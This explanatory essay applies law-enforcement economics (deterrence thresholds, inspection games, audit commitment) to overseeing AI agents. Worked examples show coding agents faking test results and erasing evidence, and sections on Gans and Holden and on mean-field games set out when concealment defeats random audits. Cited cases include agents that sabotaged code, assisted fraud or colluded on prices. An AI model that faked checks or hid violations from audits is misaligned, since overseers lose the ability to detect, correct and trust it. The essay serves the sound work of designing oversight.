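# When Detection and Penalties Keep Harmful AI Behaviour Within Bounds

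## The argument and what it assumes

A cost-imposition argument is a safety argument that harmful behaviour by an AI system, or by people who use one, will stay within bounds because its expected cost exceeds its expected gain. The reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Tax offices, regulators and police forces cannot watch everybody, so they inspect a fraction of what people do, punish the violations they find, and rely on the risk of punishment to deter most other people from breaking the rules. Companies that deploy AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running software with little supervision) have the same problem, because the agents produce far more work than anyone can check.

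The argument usually starts from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats crime as an ordinary choice. In his account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Earlier theories had explained crime by skull types, inheritance, upbringing or disenchantment with society. Becker held that offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in their benefits and costs.

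The theory is easy to apply to machines because it needs payoffs and probabilities but no account of psychology. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to one AI model that writes code and another that audits it, with training rewards in place of fines. In the paper's narrow sense of the word, a model has an "incentive" to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

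Some evidence suggests that current agents respond to payoffs roughly as the theory requires. In an experiment that the Harvard Gazette (2026) described, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung asked AI agents to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise its profits. The instructions neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it, and agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices. Soltes called this deliberate. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of the year's incidents with AI agents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) call the systems deviant, not criminal, because "crime" implies an intent that they do not think the systems have. The basic inequality probably applies on either reading, since it can describe an agent that calculates or one that training has shaped to act as if it did. But a calculating agent responds to the penalty it expects, while a trained habit depends on the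 penalties applied during training.

### Two versions of the inequality

Let G be how much more the agent gains from an undetected violation than from its best permitted action. Let p be the probability that someone catches the violation, allowing for any attempt to hide it, and let R be the penalty, meaning what the agent loses if caught, in addition to G.

In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the proceeds, G, even if caught, and receives the punishment, R, with probability p. A violation is then worth G − pR to a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average outcome. The agent has no reason to violate once the expected penalty, pR, exceeds G. The model of Agarwal and colleagues also has this form, because the code-writing model keeps the extra utility it gets from misbehaving even after an audit.

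Often, though, a caught agent loses the gain as well, like a student whose exam mark the university annuls. The violation is then worth (1 − p)G − pR, and honesty is at least as good when

p(G + R) ≥ G, which is the same as p ≥ G/(G + R).

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses this version for audits of private datasets. When an audit always exposes a violation, the right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit probability at which the agent gains nothing by violating. Setting R to zero gives p ≥ 1, so forfeiture alone (taking away only the gain) works only if the overseer catches every violation.

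The choice of version also changes how to read the evidence on offenders. Judges have long observed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and Becker inferred that offenders must like risk. According to FindLaw's survey of economic models of crime, Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that this inference fails if a caught offender also loses the gain. In the formula, raising p makes both the penalty and the loss of the gain more likely, whereas raising R only increases the penalty. So even a risk-neutral agent responds more to a 10% rise in p than to a 10% rise in R.

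### A coding agent that can fake a test

Suppose a coding agent cannot finish a task honestly but can fake a test result so that the work appears to pass. An undetected fake is worth 1 more to the agent than reporting the failure. The overseer audits a random 5% of the agent's work. An audit always exposes a fake, and an agent that is caught loses the credit for the task.

The penalty then has to be at least 19. At exactly 19, the agent gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses 19 in the other 5%, which averages to zero. (If a caught agent kept its gain, the break-even penalty would be 20.) Auditing half the work lowers the required penalty to 1, and auditing 1% raises it to 99.

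An overseer would like this trade because audits cost money and the threat of a penalty seems nearly free. The cheapest policy is then to audit very little and threaten a severe penalty. Becker derived this result for risk-neutral offenders, with p lowered almost to zero and the punishment raised to compensate. With people, the policy stops well short of that extreme because there are limits on how much anyone can pay and on what courts will impose.

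### No violations, or bounded harm

People draw two conclusions from this inequality and often treat them as the same. The first is that no agent commits a violation. The second is that some agents do, but expected total harm stays below a stated limit.

The inequality must hold for every type of agent to prevent all violations, including the type with the most to gain. Suppose the overseer runs 1,000 coding agents, and 20 of them value a fake at 3 instead of 1. The penalty of 19 is enough to deter the other 980, but these 20 still gain 1.9 on average from a fake, so they fake. If each fakes once, the overseer catches about one and misses the other 19.

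Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each fake does, and the inequality has no term for this. If each fake takes somebody an hour to debug, 19 of them hardly matter. If a single one could disable a power grid, the bounded-harm conclusion fails even though 98% of the agents did not fake. The conclusion therefore needs a cap on the damage per violation and an estimate of how many violations get through. That number also depends on whether the agents differ from each other. A thousand copies of one model may well share a type, in which case the number that fake could be closer to zero or 1,000 than to 20.

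Becker was mostly interested in bounded harm. He noted that a society which cared only about deterrence could cut offences "almost at will" by raising p close to 1 and setting punishments above the gain. He asked instead "how many offenses should be permitted", and answered by minimising the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the social cost of punishing them. Because catching and punishing people is expensive, the minimum generally leaves some offences in place.

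Random audits are also much better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single act. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if auditors check each item in a dataset with probability 10%, they have a more than 99% chance of checking at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of checking a lone bad item. At the coding agent's 5% audit rate, the chances are 92% for fifty fakes and 5% for one. This is a problem for safety arguments about severe harm, because a single act may cause all the damage and catching it afterwards may be too late.

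Harm does not always fall smoothly as monitoring increases. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, modelled a regulator that uses AI to watch a firm, and found that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. The problem is worst when human reviewers must confirm what the AI flags and have no time to spare. An overseer with half the monitoring needed for deterrence may therefore get less than half the benefit.

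### Penalty, denial and the two adversaries

A penalty works by influencing the agent's decision, while denial makes a violation less likely to succeed. If the overseer moves the coding agent's tests to a machine where only one fake in ten works, the agent expects to gain less from faking, so the required penalty drops from 19 to 1.9. More importantly, nine fakes in ten now fail even if the agent is indifferent to penalties. Monitoring can serve either purpose. An alarm that halts an action before it takes effect is denial, while a log read a week later only supports a penalty.

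Criminologists call a similar approach situational crime prevention, and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply it to AI agents. It makes offences harder, riskier and less rewarding, and largely does not depend on knowing what the offender wants. Its well-known weakness is displacement, in which offenders who find one route blocked may look for another.

The argument has to cover two different adversaries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse, where a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Its approach to misuse relies heavily on denial, such as limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. A person who attacks with AI has money, time and liberty to lose, so the older theory fits fairly well, although AI may make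 each attempt much cheaper. It is far less clear what would count as a penalty for a misaligned model.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes misaligned behaviour in leading models, which sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Misaligned systems can also work with malicious people, and Shah and colleagues mention that a system might recruit such a person to help it steal its own weights. Research on AI control also aims to limit the harm that a possibly hostile model can do.

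### The premises

For the inequality to support either conclusion about real agents, all of the following have to be at least roughly true.

- The gain is limited. At a 5% audit rate the penalty must be 19 times the gain, whatever the gain is. Some violations might be worth so much to an agent that no available penalty is large enough, and the worst case is a violation that removes the overseer's power to punish.

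- Evidence of the violation survives concealment. If the coding agent can clean up well enough that half of all audits miss the fake, p falls to 2.5% and the required penalty rises to 39. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models a July 2026 attack by AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, adds that agents have every reason to attack an audit that they believe in and can reach.

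- The agent cannot learn the audit draw, meaning the random choice of what to inspect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal AI agents, randomises its audits on the grounds that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games the system. Secretly repeating the draw is nearly as bad. Karamuk and colleagues consider a cheat who can take five hidden draws and keep the most favourable one. At a 10% audit rate, the required penalty goes from 9 times the gain to 99,999 times.

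- The penalty matters to the agent, and the overseer will really apply it. In *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), the penalty is loss of access to tools or deployment, and it arrives only after a block of reviews, so an agent that discounts the future gives it less weight. Kolt (2026), writing on agency law, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Overseers have incentives too. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, heavy penalties make violations rare, and the auditor then has little reason to keep paying for audits. At the game's equilibrium, doubling the penalty just halves the audit rate and leaves the share of violations where it was. (That equilibrium is generally unstable, which is why they keep adjusting the rewards during training.) An overseer with commitment, who binds itself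 to an audit rate beforehand, avoids this trap.

- The agent's beliefs about p are accurate enough. An agent that thinks audits are rarer than they are will violate despite an adequate penalty. Errors in the other direction help the overseer, and *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* treats the perceived risk of detection as something defenders can raise, for instance with honeytokens, decoy data that alert them when an intruder touches it. The model takes that perceived risk as a known constant, however, and an agent unsure whether any decoys exist may not behave as though it faced the average risk. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, go further and study an overseer that can neither punish nor restrict an AI system. Doubt about whether a task is real or a test can still discipline the system.

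- A permitted alternative is worth choosing. G is a difference, so it grows when the honest option gets worse. If reporting a failed task costs the coding agent 2 instead of nothing, its gain from faking becomes 3 and the required penalty 57. Lemieux and Abouzeid find this pattern in the 2026 incidents: an agent had a goal, found the sanctioned route blocked, and substituted its own. They recommend feasible goals and approved ways to stop. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a way for the problem to feed on itself. Its agents split their capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. As total diversion rises, so does the chance that people lose part of the profits, which makes useful work less attractive to every agent.

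- The overseer's estimates are right. A risk-neutral agent in the example fakes every time at a penalty of 18 and never at 20. An overseer who sets the penalty at 19 because it believes the gain is 1 has no margin for error, and if the true gain is 1.1 the calculation recommends a policy under which the agent always cheats.

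## Enforcement theory for human offenders

Becker argued that severe penalties can replace frequent inspections, and economists have since studied when this fails. Suppose an employer audits 10% of expense claims. An employee who pads a claim by $100 keeps the money unless an audit exposes the padding, in which case the employee repays it and loses another $900, perhaps through an unpaid suspension. This is just enough to deter a risk-neutral employee. Auditing 5% of claims and raising the $900 penalty to $1,900 deters the employee equally well and halves the cost of audits.

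The case for rare, heavy penalties is even stronger for people who dislike risk, because such penalties are a bigger gamble than frequent, light ones with the same average. Becker thought this argument helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals so harshly while catching few of them. Employing fewer police and judges saved money and had no obvious drawback. He did mention one possible drawback: judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising the penalty makes conviction less likely.

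### Limits on severe penalties

The most basic limit on financial penalties is the offender's wealth, because liability beyond what a person owns adds no incentive. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Overseers will audit too rarely if they ignore the limits on what an offender can pay. Suppose someone can gain $10,000 from a fraud and faces a nominal fine of $100,000, but has only $30,000 to lose. An overseer who assumes the full fine can be collected will conclude from p ≥ G/(G + R) that auditing 9.1% of cases is enough. The true threshold is 25%, and at 9.1% the fraud is still worth about $6,400 on average.

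In Shavell's own model, which is about accidents, a penalty for careless conduct can influence people who are too poor to be influenced by a penalty for harm. Suppose a precaution costs an injurer the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident must pay for it, but an injurer with $30,000 can lose no more than that. The precaution therefore saves this injurer only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, and they skip it. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who took proper care owes nothing, so the precaution removes the whole expected liability of 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, and the same injurer takes it. In this example, neither rule works on anyone with less than $20,000.

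Insurance doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would cover losses the injurer would never have had to pay, so many such people will sensibly decline. Those who do buy cover may become less careful unless the insurer can observe how careful they are.

A second limit concerns offenders who can choose between a lesser crime and a worse one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The thief has no incentive to choose the lesser crime, an incentive economists call marginal deterrence. To provide it, according to Stigler, the expected penalty must rise at least as fast as the gain when an offender moves to a larger crime.

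If the penalty for the worse crime is already at its ceiling, the only way to create this difference is to lower the penalty for the lesser one. Suppose an offender can gain $8,000 from a fraud that does little damage or $10,000 from one that does a great deal. Audits cover 10% of cases, and an offender who is caught loses the gain and pays the maximum penalty of $30,000 for either fraud. The lesser fraud is worth $4,200 on average and the worse one $6,000, so the offender picks the worse one. If the penalty for the lesser fraud drops to $10,000, its value rises to $6,200 and the offender switches to it. But more people now commit the lesser fraud, because the old penalty deterred everyone who stood to gain less than about $3,300 and the new one deters only those who stand to gain less than about $1,100. An overseer could avoid this loss of deterrence by auditing more, but the severe penalties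 were supposed to save that expense.

Stigler added that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because honesty then offers less protection from punishment. In the expense example, suppose one in five audits of honest claims wrongly ends in the $900 penalty. The employer must then audit 12.2% of claims instead of 10% to get the same deterrence. A more severe penalty doesn't remove this problem, because the wrongly accused receive it too.

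### Offenders who hide

The swap also assumes that the employer alone sets the chance of detection, but real offenders lower it by shredding documents and forging receipts. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that when offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught, the best fine is not necessarily the largest possible.

The expense example shows how this can happen. Suppose a forged receipt costs the employee $30 and lowers the chance of detection by two percentage points. When the employer audits 10% of claims and a caught employee loses $1,000 in total, the forgery saves $20 on average, which is less than it costs. After the switch to auditing 5% of claims with a $2,000 loss, the same forgery saves $40. An employee who pads and forges now gains $100, spends $30 on the receipt and loses an average of $60 (3% of $2,000), for a profit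 of $10. The second policy therefore no longer deters padding, even though the two policies are equivalent in Becker's calculation.

How much this matters depends on how hiding works. If the forgery instead halved the chance of detection, it would save $50 under either policy and the swap would make no difference. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) finds that the maximum fine is still the best policy, as Becker concluded, when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. The intuition is that inspecting less often then also reduces hiding.

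Even in that favourable case, Langlais found that a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes. This can happen even with one employee and three claims. Suppose the employee could pad one claim by $120 and the other two by $80 each. Audits expose 10% of padded claims, and each exposure costs the employee $900 in total. The employee pads the first claim, because $120 is more than the average loss of $90, and leaves the other two alone. Software that fakes receipts would cost $200 and reduce the chance of detection to 2% on each claim. The employee does slightly better without it, gaining $30 on average from padding one claim, compared with $26 from padding all three with the software.

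Now the employer raises the total loss from $900 to $1,100. Padding one claim without the software is worth $10, and padding all three with it is worth $14. The employee therefore buys the software and pads three times as much, while the expected number of exposures falls from 0.10 to 0.06. In this example, a penalty above roughly $1,330 would stop the padding. But an employer who stopped at $1,100 would make the problem worse and record fewer offenders. A drop in the number of people caught is therefore weak evidence of deterrence unless something else shows that the chance of catching each offender has not fallen.

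Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, reached a similar conclusion for enforcement in general. An offender can reduce the expected punishment by committing fewer crimes or by hiding better, and more punishment or policing makes both responses more attractive. If hiding is the stronger response, crime may go up.

*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) argues that punishing offenders for hiding their offences is much less effective than it looks. Punishing fraud discourages fraud, but it gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up. Punishing the cover-up likewise discourages it but gives those who still do it more reason to conceal the cover-up, and so on without end. The United States punished cover-ups after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstruction of justice for destroying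 documents, though the Supreme Court later reversed the conviction because of faulty jury instructions. In 2003 the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantially obstructive acts.

Setting the same penalty for every layer of concealment doesn't solve this, and in Sanchirico's analysis may even increase the total amount of hiding. Hiding a fraud gives the offender a chance to escape the penalty for fraud. For punishment to outweigh that benefit, the cover-up must carry a heavier penalty than the fraud, and concealing the cover-up must carry a heavier penalty still. No court could apply such a scale, because it would have to tell the layers apart while the offender tried to blur them. Sanchirico found that the federal sentencing guidelines do the opposite and recommend lower penalties for the higher layers.

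Sanchirico's alternative is to make hiding less productive, so that each extra hour or dollar an offender spends on it buys a smaller reduction in the chance of detection. Investigators can refuse to let witnesses consult notes, which makes a detailed false story harder to keep consistent. Prosecutors can offer deals to employees who come forward, which encourages employees to keep secret copies of documents that their bosses want destroyed. Neither measure depends on catching someone hiding evidence, so neither gives offenders a new reason to conceal that they are doing so. Simply making hiding more expensive isn't enough, since offenders may respond by spending more. Sanchirico would keep some penalties for obstruction, and argues only that the balance should shift away from them. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim make a related case for regulating the means of avoidance in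 advance where feasible, for example by taxing them.

Another solution is to improve what people get for obeying the rules. Nussim and Tabbach showed that better legal alternatives, such as subsidised lawful work or vocational training, reduce both crime and avoidance. An offender who hides well can escape a fine but still gives up the legal alternative. In the example of the employee with the receipt software, suppose the employer offers a flat allowance that leaves honest staff $30 better off per claim than itemising their expenses. Padding a claim requires itemising it, so the employee now gives up $30 each time. At the $1,100 level, padding one claim loses $20 on average, and buying the software to pad all three loses $76, so the employee does neither. This also costs money, because the employer pays the allowance to the many people who would have been honest anyway.

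### When the auditor also has incentives

So far this section has treated the overseer as a fixed policy, but real enforcement agencies have budgets and staff. Stigler complained that economists and legislators pay too little attention to what motivates these agencies. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission reported inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles in fiscal 1966, but it had no criterion for judging whether that was too much enforcement or too little.

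Game theorists model the problem as an inspection game, in which an auditor and a potential offender each choose the best response to the other. Let c be the cost of an audit and B the benefit to the auditor of catching a violation, with c smaller than B. If c were larger, the auditor would never audit and everyone would commit violations. If a fraction q of claims are padded, auditing one claim brings the auditor qB − c on average.

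If the auditor checked every claim, nobody would pad, and the auditor would be wasting money and would stop. If it checked none, everybody would pad, and checking would pay again. The only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, has both sides acting unpredictably. The auditor is willing to audit some claims and skip others only if audits exactly pay for themselves, so qB = c. Employees are willing to pad some claims and not others only if padding is worth exactly as much as honesty, so p(G + R) = G. This gives

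q = c/B and p = G/(G + R).

The penalty R appears only in the second formula, so it affects how often the auditor has to check to keep employees indifferent, but not how often they pad. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) presents this as a challenge to the economic approach that began with Becker. The coder and auditor models of Agarwal and colleagues reach the same kind of equilibrium.

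In the expense example, suppose an audit costs $20 and catching a padded claim is worth $200 to the employer, including the money recovered. The two penalty levels then compare as follows.

| | Penalty of $900 | Penalty of $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims audited | 10% | 5% |
| Claims padded | 10% | 10% |
| Claims padded and missed | 9% | 9.5% |
| Audit cost per claim submitted | $2 | $1 |
| Benefit from catches per claim submitted | $2 | $1 |

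Doubling or nearly doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and lets slightly more padding go unnoticed. The employer saves no money overall, because its income from catching padding falls by as much as its spending on audits.

Changing the auditor's own payoffs does reduce padding. If a better tool cuts the cost of an audit to $10, padding falls to 5% and the audit rate does not change. Doubling the value of a catch has the same effect. The finding that larger penalties do not reduce padding therefore assumes that they are worth nothing extra to the auditor. If the employer kept the penalty as income, a catch would be worth $1,100 at the lower penalty and $2,100 at the higher one, and the share of padded claims would fall from 1.8% to just under 1%. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects to Tsebelis's game on this point, arguing that the players'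 payoffs are not independent, and treats tax evasion as the clearest case.

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen made a different objection in 1992. In the game, an offender either commits a crime or doesn't, and the police either enforce the law or don't. If both sides can instead choose any level of crime or enforcement, penalties reduce crime again. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen compared the all-or-nothing choice to that of a shopper who has to buy 50 apples or none. That shopper may ignore a price cut that would have persuaded someone buying single apples to take two or three.

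Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, tried to settle the matter with a model in which offenders choose between several levels of violation. Small changes in the fines don't affect offenders' behaviour, but large enough changes can alter which violations they consider. Suppose a factory saves $10,000 by leaving out a pollution filter and keeps that saving even if inspectors catch it. If the fine is $5,000, the factory leaves the filter out even if an inspector comes every time. If the fine is $20,000, the factory complies except in a fraction c/B of cases, and inspectors come half the time. Raising the fine again to $40,000 halves the inspections but doesn't change how often the factory complies. So Tsebelis's result is best read as a claim about penalties that are already large enough to deter someone who expects an inspection, which is the same range in which Becker's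 swap operates.

### Committing to an audit rate

The most important reply to Tsebelis, which Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also made, is that the police can announce a policy and stick to it instead of waiting to see what criminals do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, where the inspector gains an advantage by moving first.

If the employer commits to auditing 11% of claims with the $900 penalty, an employee who pads expects to lose $110 to gain $100, so nobody pads. With the $1,900 penalty, auditing 5.5% of claims has the same effect, so penalties can again replace audits, as Becker said. In the equilibrium without commitment, the employer loses $10 per claim to padding, and the costs and benefits of audits cancel out. Committing to an 11% audit rate reduces the employer's total loss to $2.20 per claim, all of it spent on audits.

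The promise is hard to keep. Once nobody pads claims, every audit costs $20 and finds nothing, so a manager looking for savings will want to cut the programme. If employees expect that cut, padding becomes worthwhile again. The employer therefore needs a way to make the commitment binding, such as an audit office with a protected budget or a contract that fixes the audit rate. Publicly announcing an 11% audit rate is not enough if the employer can quietly audit 3%.

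Commitment can also be a disadvantage, because an overseer that fixes its policy in advance can't react to events. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, study cases in which enforcement can repair harm as well as deter it. An environmental agency that waits can match its response to the size of a spill, while one that has committed to a uniform policy may put too much effort into investigating small spills.

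A natural compromise is to commit to a rule that adjusts the audit rate to what people report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out when this helps. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit programme that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can check only some of the claims. In their model, each applicant in a large population has a true category, such as an income bracket, and may report a different one that pays more. The agency commits to an audit policy, and then the applicants respond. Where several responses are possible, Das and colleagues assume the one worst for the agency.

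The analysis begins with a fixed audit rate for each category an applicant can report. In a small example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Anyone who falsely claims the higher payment and is audited pays a penalty of 4, and each audit costs the agency 1. A low-category applicant gets 1 by being honest and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, where p is the audit rate, so lying is worthwhile only if p is below 25%. (In the notation used earlier, G is 1 and R is 3.) Just below 25%, everyone claims the higher payment and the agency's payoff is about 0.25 per applicant. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payoff is about 1.88.

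At exactly 25%, low-category applicants are indifferent and might all lie, so the agency must audit slightly more than this threshold. However small the margin, a smaller one would cost less. An exact optimum may therefore not exist, but Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the best achievable payoff as the agency likes. An overseer unsure of the true threshold loses far more by auditing slightly too little than by auditing slightly too much.

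They also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never make the agency worse off. If the penalty in the example doubles to 8, the agency can halve its audit rate and save money without changing applicants' incentives. This is Becker's swap, and Tsebelis's result doesn't undo it here because the overseer commits to its audit policy. The best policy doesn't always eliminate lying, though. In simulations with three categories, when most applicants belonged to the top category, the agency did better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough audits to keep the rest honest.

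Adaptive policies, which set audit rates after seeing how many people reported each category, offer no advantage when the agency can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price. Applicants care only about the audit rates that result, so any pattern of reports that is stable under an adaptive policy would also be stable if the agency had fixed those rates from the start. When several patterns are possible, an adaptive policy could help by ruling out bad ones, for instance by threatening to audit everyone if the reports look wrong, but Das and colleagues show that well-chosen fixed rates can get arbitrarily close to the same payoff.

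Much of this proof depends on two assumptions. First, the population must be so large that no single applicant can shift the overall pattern of reports, which would not hold for a few offenders acting together. Second, penalties must not grow proportionally faster than the payments people can claim. Many real penalties satisfy the second assumption, including Virginia's charge for toll evasion, which is the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100.

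When the number of audits is capped, widespread lying can lower each liar's chance of being audited enough to make lying worthwhile. Suppose the same example has 1,000 applicants and the agency can carry out 150 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the agency can audit 30% of them, which is enough to make lying not worthwhile. If all 1,000 claim it, the agency can audit only 15%, which is too few to deter lying. Either situation can persist once it is established. Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer, no policy, fixed or adaptive, can rule out the situation in which everyone claims the higher payment, but that an adaptive policy can do so with more than 250. The agency therefore needs a budget large enough for the worst case, even though an honest population would need only about half as many audits.

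The agency may not know how many applicants belong to each category, and the mix may change from one round to the next. For this case, Das and colleagues provide a learning method whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero over time. The agency still needs to know the payments and penalties.

Das and colleagues assume that an audit always reveals a false report, and they leave noisy or partial verification for future work. Applicants in their model therefore gain nothing from forging documents, and the harmful effects of severe penalties that Malik, Langlais, and Nussim and Tabbach identified cannot arise. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models commitment and concealment together, with AI agents in place of human offenders.

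## Models of AI agents that can conceal violations

Gans and Holden's model resembles the earlier ones in which offenders spend resources to hide, but their overseer has more power. A court has to accept an offender's preferences, whereas a company that trains an AI agent writes the objective the agent learns from, so it can decide how heavily to penalise a detected violation. The company must still act on evidence, which the agent may be able to alter.

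### How the agent decides

In Gans and Holden's model, the overseer moves first. It sets the penalties and commits to a lottery over evaluators, fixing in advance the probability that each one will check the agent's work. The agent knows these probabilities but not which evaluator is drawn. It chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it picks the unauthorised one, it also decides how thoroughly to hide it, for instance by rewriting its command history. Agents differ in how much they gain and how easily they can hide a violation, and the overseer doesn't know which type of agent it faces.

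In the notation used earlier, suppose hiding costs the agent k and leaves a probability s that an audit exposes the violation. If the overseer audits a fraction a of the work, the detection probability p is a × s, and a violation is worth

G − k − as(G + R).

The agent stays honest only if this is zero or less for every way of hiding it could choose. The audit rate must therefore satisfy

a ≥ (G − k) / (s(G + R))

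for all of them. The most demanding case is the way of hiding with the largest ratio of net gain, G − k, to surviving evidence, s.

In the earlier example of 1,000 coding agents, 980 value an undetected fake at 1, the other 20 value it at 3, and the penalty is 19. Suppose each agent can now spend 1.5 on a clean-up that leaves only a 10% chance that an audit exposes the fake.

If the overseer audits 4% of the work, all 1,000 agents fake without cleaning up, and the overseer catches about 40 of them. If it audits 10%, the 980 stop, because an open fake now loses money on average and a clean-up costs more than the fake is worth to them. The other 20 keep faking but start to clean up to hide their fakes, because a hidden fake brings them 1.28 on average and an open one would bring 0.8. The chance of catching each of them falls from 4% to 1%, even though the overseer audits two and a half times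 as much.

Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some agents, while those that still violate hide more. The catch rate, meaning the chance of detecting an agent that still violates, may rise or fall. At the higher audit rate in the example, the overseer most likely catches nobody and could wrongly conclude that faking has stopped, when it has only become much rarer.

They also show that an agent that continues to violate can do more harm to third parties under stronger auditing, because hiding a violation can itself be harmful. Suppose each open fake takes somebody an hour to debug, and hiding one also means deleting shared logs that take another 100 hours to rebuild. The 1,000 open fakes under the weaker policy waste 1,000 hours, while the 20 hidden ones under the stronger policy waste 2,020, so the damage roughly doubles even though the stronger policy prevents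 98% of violations.

Agents' efforts to defeat an audit can also rise very steeply as they become more confident that it exists. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* simulates an illustrative population in which no agents join an attack on the audit when they think the audit is 20% likely to exist. About two thirds join at 28%, and all of them do by 40%. The exact thresholds mean little because they come from assumed preferences, but an overseer that publicises its audits should probably not expect a gradual response.

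All of this can happen without an agent that calculates. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) treats a training penalty for detected cheating as a form of natural selection, which favours whatever behaviour escapes the penalty. On tasks that a system is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest effort. On other tasks, hidden cheating replaces open cheating whenever the disadvantage of hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating is rewarded more than honest work. The 20 agents in the example meet both conditions.

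Hochberg also proposes telling the two outcomes apart by comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor finds less and less cheating while the independent monitor finds as much as before, the system has probably learned to hide it. The comparison depends on knowing how often each monitor makes mistakes.

### When rare audits are enough

The overseer in the example could deter the last 20 agents by auditing 68% of the work. It could also keep audits rare and raise the penalty, as Becker suggested. The following penalties are just large enough to deter those agents.

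| Share of work audited | Penalty needed if agents cannot hide | Penalty needed if a clean-up leaves 10% of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 147 |
| 5% | 57 | 297 |
| 1% | 297 | 1,497 |

At a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 297, the agent loses 12 on average from an open fake. It gains 3 from a hidden one, but loses 1.5 in covering it up and another 1.5 in expected sanctions, for a net gain of exactly zero. Deterrence succeeds, but concealment makes the required penalty about five times as large.

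Gans and Holden prove a general version of this. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will be audited, and the overseer can raise the penalty beyond forfeiture. The result also covers agents with several ways to violate. Each way needs its own audit rate, but doubling a caught agent's total loss halves all these rates, so even a small audit budget can be enough.

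This is a stronger conclusion than the economics of law enforcement usually allows. A person's wealth limits the penalty, and an employee who faces a small chance of ruin will want higher pay. An AI agent has no wealth to limit the penalty and does not negotiate its terms. But Gans and Holden add that a penalty written into an objective may not change how the agent actually ranks its options, in which case a penalty of 297 may deter no better than one of 3.

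### Evidence that the agent can erase

Suppose the same clean-up, still at a cost of 1.5, removes every trace. A hidden fake is then worth 1.5 to the 20 agents whatever the overseer does. Even if the overseer audited all the work and set the penalty at a million, these agents would still fake, because the audits would find nothing. As Gans and Holden put it, no sanction or audit probability deters every type once an agent can erase the evidence at a private cost below its gain.

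This failure can occur even if the agent can't erase the evidence completely. Suppose each round of cleaning halves the chance that an audit exposes the fake, and that the first round reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and so on. The total reduction never exceeds 1, so the agent keeps a gain of at least 2 before any penalty, while the detection probability shrinks towards zero. For any penalty the overseer chooses, enough rounds of cleaning will make the expected penalty too small to deter the agent.

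If each round costs a steady 0.1 instead, a penalty can work, but at a 5% audit rate it is slightly over one billion. A safety argument that relies on this theorem therefore needs an estimate of how much evidence survives, not just proof that some does.

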